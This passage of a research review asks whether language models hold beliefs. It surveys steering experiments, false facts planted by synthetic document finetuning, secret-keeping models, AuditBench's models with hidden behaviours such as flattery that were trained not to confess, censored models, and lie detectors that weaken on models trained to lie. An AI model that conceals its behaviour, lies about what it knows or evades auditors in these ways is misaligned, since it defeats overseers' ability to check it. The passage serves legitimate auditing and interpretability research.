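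### Truth directions that fail to steer

Some directions used to detect truth or correctness also change what models do when a model's internal states are pushed along them. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) derives a direction for correctness from 200 questions and tests it on 617 others. Going from the strongest push one way to the strongest push the other way changed Qwen2-7B's results by 9.1 percentage points, compared with −0.8 for a random direction. All six models in the study showed an effect of at least 4 points specific to the learned direction.

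But many attempts fail. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe recovered the truth perfectly, but small pushes along its direction had no consistent effect in 1,000 trials at each strength. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), none of seven ways of choosing a direction for correctness consistently improved performance on new questions, though the tests were small. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) shows no correlation on medical questions between a probe's confidence about a case and the effect of steering on it. Erasing the concept the probe detected lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, so the model may also use that part of its activations for other necessary work.

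A direction that tracks truth across domains is not necessarily better for steering a model's answers. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a test on Llama-8B with 1,024 factual questions. Steering with most of the directions that tracked truth in a single domain made the answers more truthful, but steering with the one that tracked it across domains made them slightly less truthful. This complicates Herrmann and Levinstein's view that a belief state should be both uniform across domains and used by the model.

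Other failures reveal little about the model. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) first checked its method by steering towards a different answer at the point where the model gives its answer. The answer changed in none of 400 cases, so the paper drew no conclusion from the rest of the steering experiment. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), steering towards a particular action produced that action in 3.6 per cent of cases, the same rate as steering at random. The study had no direction known to work in that model, so either the direction or the method could be at fault. The strength of the steering also matters, and *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) recommends setting it separately for each probe, model, data set and layer, and separating any effect on truthfulness from the general shift that steering causes.

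An experiment with games comes closer to testing Ramsey's link between belief and action. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), researchers steered models' representations of an opponent's strategy or, in a simple form of poker, of the opponent's hidden card. The models' play changed consistently but only a little, and steering the representations towards the truth did not reliably change the models' strategy in the right way. The representations seem to influence the models' choices, but much less than a player's beliefs about an opponent's cards should.

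### A belief or a plan to speak

A direction in a model's internal states that changes the confidence it writes might represent the model's credence, or only a plan to write a high number. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) obtained a direction for written confidence by asking three open models the same questions under 11 instructions that called for different levels of confidence. This direction was at right angles to the direction for calibration. Such a direction is more likely to represent how sure the model has been told to sound than how sure it is.

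A belief should affect different answers in different ways. Suppose a direction makes a model more likely to say "yes" when a doctor asks whether a patient has kidney disease. The researchers could then ask whether the patient's kidneys are healthy. "Yes" should become less likely if the direction represents belief in the disease, but more likely if it represents a plan to say "yes". The researchers could also check whether the model orders a blood test or avoids drugs that strain the kidneys, since there is no reason to expect a plan to write a particular answer to affect all of these responses.

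*Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) cites a definition by Hanna and Ameisen, in which a plan influences both a future word and the words that prepare for it. Testing for this influence requires an intervention because, as *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) notes, readable information about what comes next may only be anticipation. In an exploratory experiment in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, swapping whole activations often changed which candidate answer the model mentioned next but had little effect on its eventual answer, so the swapped states seem to have been mostly about the next mention.

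It is also possible to change a belief without changing the next word at all. Suppose a sequence comes from a process with three hidden states, in which the next symbol is X with probability 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. An observer who gives the states probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 expects X with probability

0.3 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.5.

An observer who gives them 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 also expects X with probability 0.5, but may expect something different later in the sequence. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) describes steering along differences of this kind. Later layers mostly preserved the change when the researchers steered in the second half of the network, but often undid it when they steered earlier. So these models represent more about the process than they need to predict the next symbol. That is hard to explain if the state is only a plan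 for the next word, though it could still be a plan for later ones.

Another test is whether steering can substitute for evidence. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats steering and examples in the prompt as two ways of updating the same belief. A formula based on this idea accurately predicted models' behaviour from the length of the prompt and the strength of the steering. A credence should behave this way because it depends on the total evidence, as a doctor's confidence in a diagnosis does. But examples in a prompt can also change what a model plans to write, so the formula's success does not rule out that the models' behaviour reflects a plan rather than a belief.

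### Behaviour as the check

All of these tests rely on behaviour at some point. The confidence direction in Gemma came from answers to which the model had given high or low confidence ratings, and the evidence that it represented confidence was that adding it raised the ratings. If the ratings had misstated the model's credences, the direction would have had the same error.

For the drug company's model, a direction based on the model's reports would class patients at real risk of kidney disease as low-risk. A direction based on the patients' true diagnoses might capture the risk, but steering along it might not change the model's answers, because training has taught the model to write "2 per cent" whatever the risk. To show that the model still used the information, researchers would have to find another behaviour that depended on it, such as the model's predictions of the next test results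 in a patient's notes.

Interventions can still reveal differences that questions cannot. Two models could give the same answers to every prompt but react differently when a researcher swaps a single activation. For example, one might store a confidence level after each answer, while the other computes it only when asked. That difference would matter to a representationalist. However, the reaction to a swap shows only which state produces an answer. To establish that the state is a belief, researchers need at least some cases in which they already know what the model believes.

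## Tests on models given known beliefs or secrets

Researchers can train a model themselves so that they have good reason to think they know what it believes. They teach it a falsehood, a secret or a habit of answering wrongly, then test whether they can recover what they taught by using questions or probes. They can check the results against their training records.

Researchers' records show what they trained a model on, but not necessarily what it believes. A model that has learned to say that a patient is healthy might believe it, be lying, or have a verbal habit that involves no view about the patient. A planted belief may also be stored differently from an ordinary one. Intensive training on one subject can leave traces in the activations that would be absent if the model had learned the same thing from pages scattered among billions of others.

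### Alice and Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) made 96 "quirky" models by training eight small language models on each of 12 sets of questions. A quirky model answers correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and makes a systematic mistake when it mentions Bob. For example, Bob thinks a city is in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich, so he puts Cape Town in the north.

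The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts, where the right answer and the model's answer are the same, so a probe could learn to detect either one, as with the two reporters in Christiano and colleagues' vault example. They then tested the probes on Bob's prompts, where the two answers differ. Probes on the middle layers mostly matched the right answer, while those on later layers sometimes matched Bob's.

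In the hardest test, the probes learned from the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and had to judge the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best kind of probe scored a true answer above a false one in 79 per cent of random pairs. A probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers managed 53 per cent, and one that learned and was tested on Alice's prompts managed 87. The best probe therefore recovered

(79 − 53) / (87 − 53)

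or about three-quarters of the difference. Without the jump from easy to hard questions, it recovered 89 per cent. Contrast-consistent search did much worse. It recovered 54 per cent in the hardest test when it learned from Alice's easy questions, and only 15 per cent when it learned from all the questions without labels, which is how its inventors meant people to use it.

This is good evidence that a network can represent the truth separately from what it is about to write. It is weaker evidence about concealment, because several of the question sets asked what Bob thinks. A model that answers yes to "Does Bob think that Cape Town is in the Northern hemisphere?" has told the truth about Bob without concealing anything.

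### Planting a falsehood

Mallen and colleagues added errors to models that could already answer correctly, whereas Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to replace the correct belief. One of their 24 false claims was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. For each claim, they began with a description of a world in which it is true. A language model then wrote 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles and textbook chapters, averaging about 500 tokens each. Slocum and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B to predict the text of these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

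They compared this method, called synthetic document finetuning, with two others. One put a persuasive prompt, chosen from 20 candidates, before each question. The other, AlphaEdit, altered the network's parameters directly to replace one association with another.

Their first measure of a belief's depth is whether the model uses the claim in related tasks. For instance, they asked models to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. Documents and prompts led models to use the false claims, though less so for the most blatant ones, while AlphaEdit mostly failed.

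The second measure is whether the claim survives a challenge. In one test, the model was warned that its training had included something false and asked what it actually believed. In another, a second model argued against the claim for four turns. Document-trained models usually kept their claims, while prompted models often gave them up. Longer reasoning made little difference. A document-trained Qwen3-32B changed its position during its reasoning in at most about 10 per cent of cases, even when told to look for contradictions.

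The third measure was how closely the planted claims resembled true beliefs inside the model. An ordinary truth probe classed most of them as true. Slocum and colleagues then ran a stricter test on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They planted 20 false claims and 20 true ones, added 20 subjects on which they had not trained the model, and looked for any direction that separated truth from falsehood across all 60. They tested each subject with a probe trained on the other 59.

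| Kind of falsehood | Example | Stricter probe |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Missed all |
| Event before the data ended | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 | Missed 3 of 5 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Detected |
| Blatant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Detected |

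Plausible falsehoods were easier to plant. The probability that the untrained model assigned to the false answer explained about 60 per cent of the variation in success on most measures. Blatant falsehoods were also the least stable when challenged. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text containing it.

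The behavioural and internal measures sometimes disagreed. The ordinary probe classed most of the prompted falsehoods as true, although the models readily abandoned them. Models mostly maintained the subtle technical errors when challenged, yet the stricter probe could distinguish these errors from genuine knowledge. Slocum and colleagues point out that a detectable difference does not necessarily mean disbelief. Their synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected a trace of that style. It is also unclear why the prompted models abandoned the falsehoods. A model told to answer from what it actually believes may take this as permission to ignore the earlier prompt.

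One result makes the planted claims look less like ordinary beliefs. Slocum and colleagues put a notice on every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make a language model believe something false. The models recognised the documents as false when asked, but training on them still planted all but the blatant falsehoods about as well as training without the notices. A person who read 40,000 pages marked as fake would not normally believe them. Planting failed for all the claims only when the researchers trained the model on conversations in which it was instructed to pretend, then removed those instructions. The method seems to work more by repetition than by persuasion. If beliefs must respond to evidence, this is a reason to doubt that the planted claims are beliefs, although a belief can have a bad cause and still guide behaviour normally afterwards.

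### Believing whatever the prompt states

Synthetic document finetuning needs a new training run for every set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train a single model that would believe any claim placed in a marked part of its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false claims, putting the relevant claim before each document, and then tested the model on new claims.

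The "belief rate" is the share of replies that rely on the claim without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions, it rose from 9 per cent for the original model to 65 per cent after training on 100 claims and 86 per cent after 10,000. When a question presupposed the truth or a user challenged the claim, the model kept to the claim less often than models trained on that claim alone.

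Part of the rise reflects how the model talks about its source. In a smaller test, the original model already went along with the claim in 30 per cent of replies, but it did so without mentioning the prompt in only 8 per cent. Sutradhar and Roger count replies that mention the prompt as failures because they want the model to treat the claim like any other fact it knows. That requirement is stricter than belief, since someone who says "according to the memo, the meeting is at three" may well believe the memo.

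They also used the Jacobian lens to measure how strongly words such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared in the middle layers. The original model showed many signs of rejecting a false claim in its prompt. In the trained model, the readings for a false claim were much like those for a true one. This counts against the idea that the model was only pretending to believe the claim, though a network could perhaps reject a claim without any of the measured words appearing.

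Finally, they rewarded the model for acting on the claim without mentioning the prompt, and the belief rate rose further. They warn that this reward could teach the model to hide where the claim came from without strengthening its belief in it. A test of belief is much less informative once developers train a model to pass it. Questioning the drug company's model has the same problem.

### Models that keep a secret

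A planted secret tests something slightly different, because the model has to use information that it denies having. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of such models. One gives hints about a secret word that never appears in its training data. Another follows an encoded instruction in its prompt but won't reveal the instruction. The third gives advice suited to a woman (or, in another version, a man) but denies knowing the user's gender.

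A smaller model, the auditor, then tried to guess each secret from a single exchange, sometimes aided by a special prompting method or a reading of the secret-keeping model's activations. When the exchange was a direct question about the secret, the best methods had the secret-keeping model continue a text that someone else had begun, rather than simply answer as the assistant. With these methods, the auditor scored over 90 per cent on the encoded instructions and the user's gender. However, guessing would score 50 per cent on gender, and the auditor had five guesses for the instructions. Readings of the activations also gave better results than the model's denial alone, but the improvement was smaller.

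Nearly every method failed when the auditor asked the model directly about its secret word. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse to answer without retrieving the secret, so its activations may contain no trace of it. Internal methods helped more when the model was giving hints or ordinary advice, because it then had to use the secret. But the auditor could sometimes work out the secret from those replies alone. These results suggest that researchers should read a model's activations while it is doing something that depends on the information, rather than while it is denying that it has any.

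The secret-word experiments also show that the way a secret is planted can make internal methods look better than they are. An earlier study, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), reported that questioning and internal methods both recovered such a word. In the first draft of the later study, internal methods again looked very effective. But the training data had contained little besides the secret, and the model's activations leaned towards the word whatever the conversation was about. The researchers then added ten times as many unrelated conversations to the training, and internal methods largely failed on direct questions about the word in the resulting models.

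### An investigator with a choice of tools

A larger comparison, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), used 56 models with planted behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country. The team planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways, using either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it, and then trained the models not to confess. An investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, talked to each model and made ten guesses about its planted behaviour. A run counted as successful if any guess was right.

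| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to complete | 58.0% |
| Many varied conversations in which the model writes the user's part | 53.2% |
| Many varied openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Internal tools helped mainly with models that had learned from documents and had received the milder training against confession. For these models, success averaged 46.9 per cent across five such tools, compared with 40.2 per cent for conversation alone. For models trained with demonstrations, the rate stayed at about 34 per cent with or without the tools. These weak results were partly due to the investigator, which often ignored useful evidence or drew the wrong conclusion from it. A better investigator might get more from the same readings.

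*AuditBench* also tests whether an investigator can identify a model's behaviour, which is easier than finding a belief. An investigator can discover that a model flatters people by watching it do so, without learning whether the model has any belief about its own flattery. The document-trained models had in effect been trained on descriptions of themselves, so there was more for an investigator to find. With the most successful tool, the investigator identified the behaviour in 86.6 per cent of runs on the document-trained models that had received the milder training.

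### Knowledge that developers suppressed

Experimenters built all of these secrets, but *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studies Chinese models whose developers train them to censor political subjects. The Qwen3 models often state falsehoods about the Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs, but they sometimes answer correctly, which suggests that they have the information. They are the closest real counterpart to the drug company's model, and MASK could make the same error with them, because they state the falsehoods in response to ordinary, neutral questions.

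Casademunt and colleagues wrote 90 questions and compiled over 1,500 facts that a good answer might include. A censored model asked to judge whether its own reply was false did nearly as well as an uncensored model. Probes trained on unrelated true and false statements were about as accurate and took less computation. The model's answers became more truthful when it continued plain text instead of replying as an assistant, when it first saw examples of truthful answers, or after it was trained to be honest about other subjects. No method removed all the falsehoods.

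So questioning was enough to expose many of the falsehoods, and the main advantage of the probes was that they used fewer resources. But the choice of questions favoured this result. The researchers preferred questions that a model sometimes answered truthfully to ones it always refused, because a truthful answer is good evidence that the model knows the fact. If training had suppressed a fact so thoroughly that the model never stated it, this approach would have given them no reason to think the model knew it.

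### Whether a planted belief is a belief

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) faced the same difficulty when testing lie detectors. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. They reviewed seven families of trained models, including those of *AuditBench* and Cywiński and colleagues, and found only limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

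Cooney and colleagues tested the gender secret with tasks unlike those used in training, such as translating "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb's ending depends on whether the speaker is a man or a woman. The earlier model that was supposed to assume its user was a woman assumed a man 23 per cent of the time. They then trained 13 new models on two versions of Qwen, each with 27 billion parameters. These models mention the secret in their reasoning but deny it in their answers. On the unfamiliar tasks, the gender models acted on the secret 60 per cent of the time when built on the older version and 78 per cent when built on the newer one. Even a model that fully believed the secret would score below 100 per cent, because some of the tasks have good answers that don't depend on gender.

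Cooney and colleagues tested three detectors that don't read the model's reasoning, first on models that a prompt had told to lie and then on the new models. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest replies it clears, so guessing scores 0.5. The last two columns show how often a lie scored higher than an honest reply it was paired with.

| Detector | Accuracy, told to lie | Accuracy, trained to lie | Lie scored higher, told | Lie scored higher, trained |
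|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 91% | 75% |
| Probe on the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 87% | 75% |
| Token probabilities for unrelated yes-or-no questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 93% | 62% |

The last column is less discouraging than the accuracy figures. The first probe still gave lies higher scores three times out of four, but its alarm threshold, set on ordinary text, was wrong for these models. Even so, nobody could use such a detector to say with confidence what a model believes. Cooney and colleagues also gave the gender secret to untrained models in a prompt. The "did you lie?" probe worked well on them, at 0.85, so training probably caused its decline. The other two detectors did poorly even on the untrained models.

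A language model that read the reasoning as well as the answer reached 0.82 on the trained models. That comparison is partly unfair, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge, because they had kept only training examples in which the secret was visible in the reasoning. They call the problem circular, since proving that a model is lying requires showing what it believes, which already takes a kind of lie detection. The test includes only lies that some method can expose, so the results probably make lie detection look easier than it is.

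The circularity is less of a problem if the evidence used to establish the belief differs in kind from the method being tested. For example, French verb endings can support the claim that a model takes its user for a woman, and a probe can then be judged on the model's denials. But which evidence counts still depends on what one thinks a belief is. An interpretationist can accept that having the belief consists in using those verb endings, tailoring advice and reasoning accordingly. A representationalist would want to rule out that training had installed separate habits, one for grammar and another for advice, with no common state behind them. Training a claim into a model does not settle whether such a state exists, and Sutradhar and Roger specify that by "believes" they mean that the model behaves as if it believes the claim.

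The studies also planted only facts that are either true or false, such as a word, a gender or an oven temperature, and no degrees of belief. An experimenter could invent a disease and train a model on the records of 1,000 fictional patients with a rash, 700 of whom have the disease. The experimenter would then know what credence the evidence supports, and could compare it with the probability the model writes, the bets it accepts and any internal quantity that seems to track its confidence. Training a second copy on records in which only 400 patients have the disease would show whether all three measures fall together.
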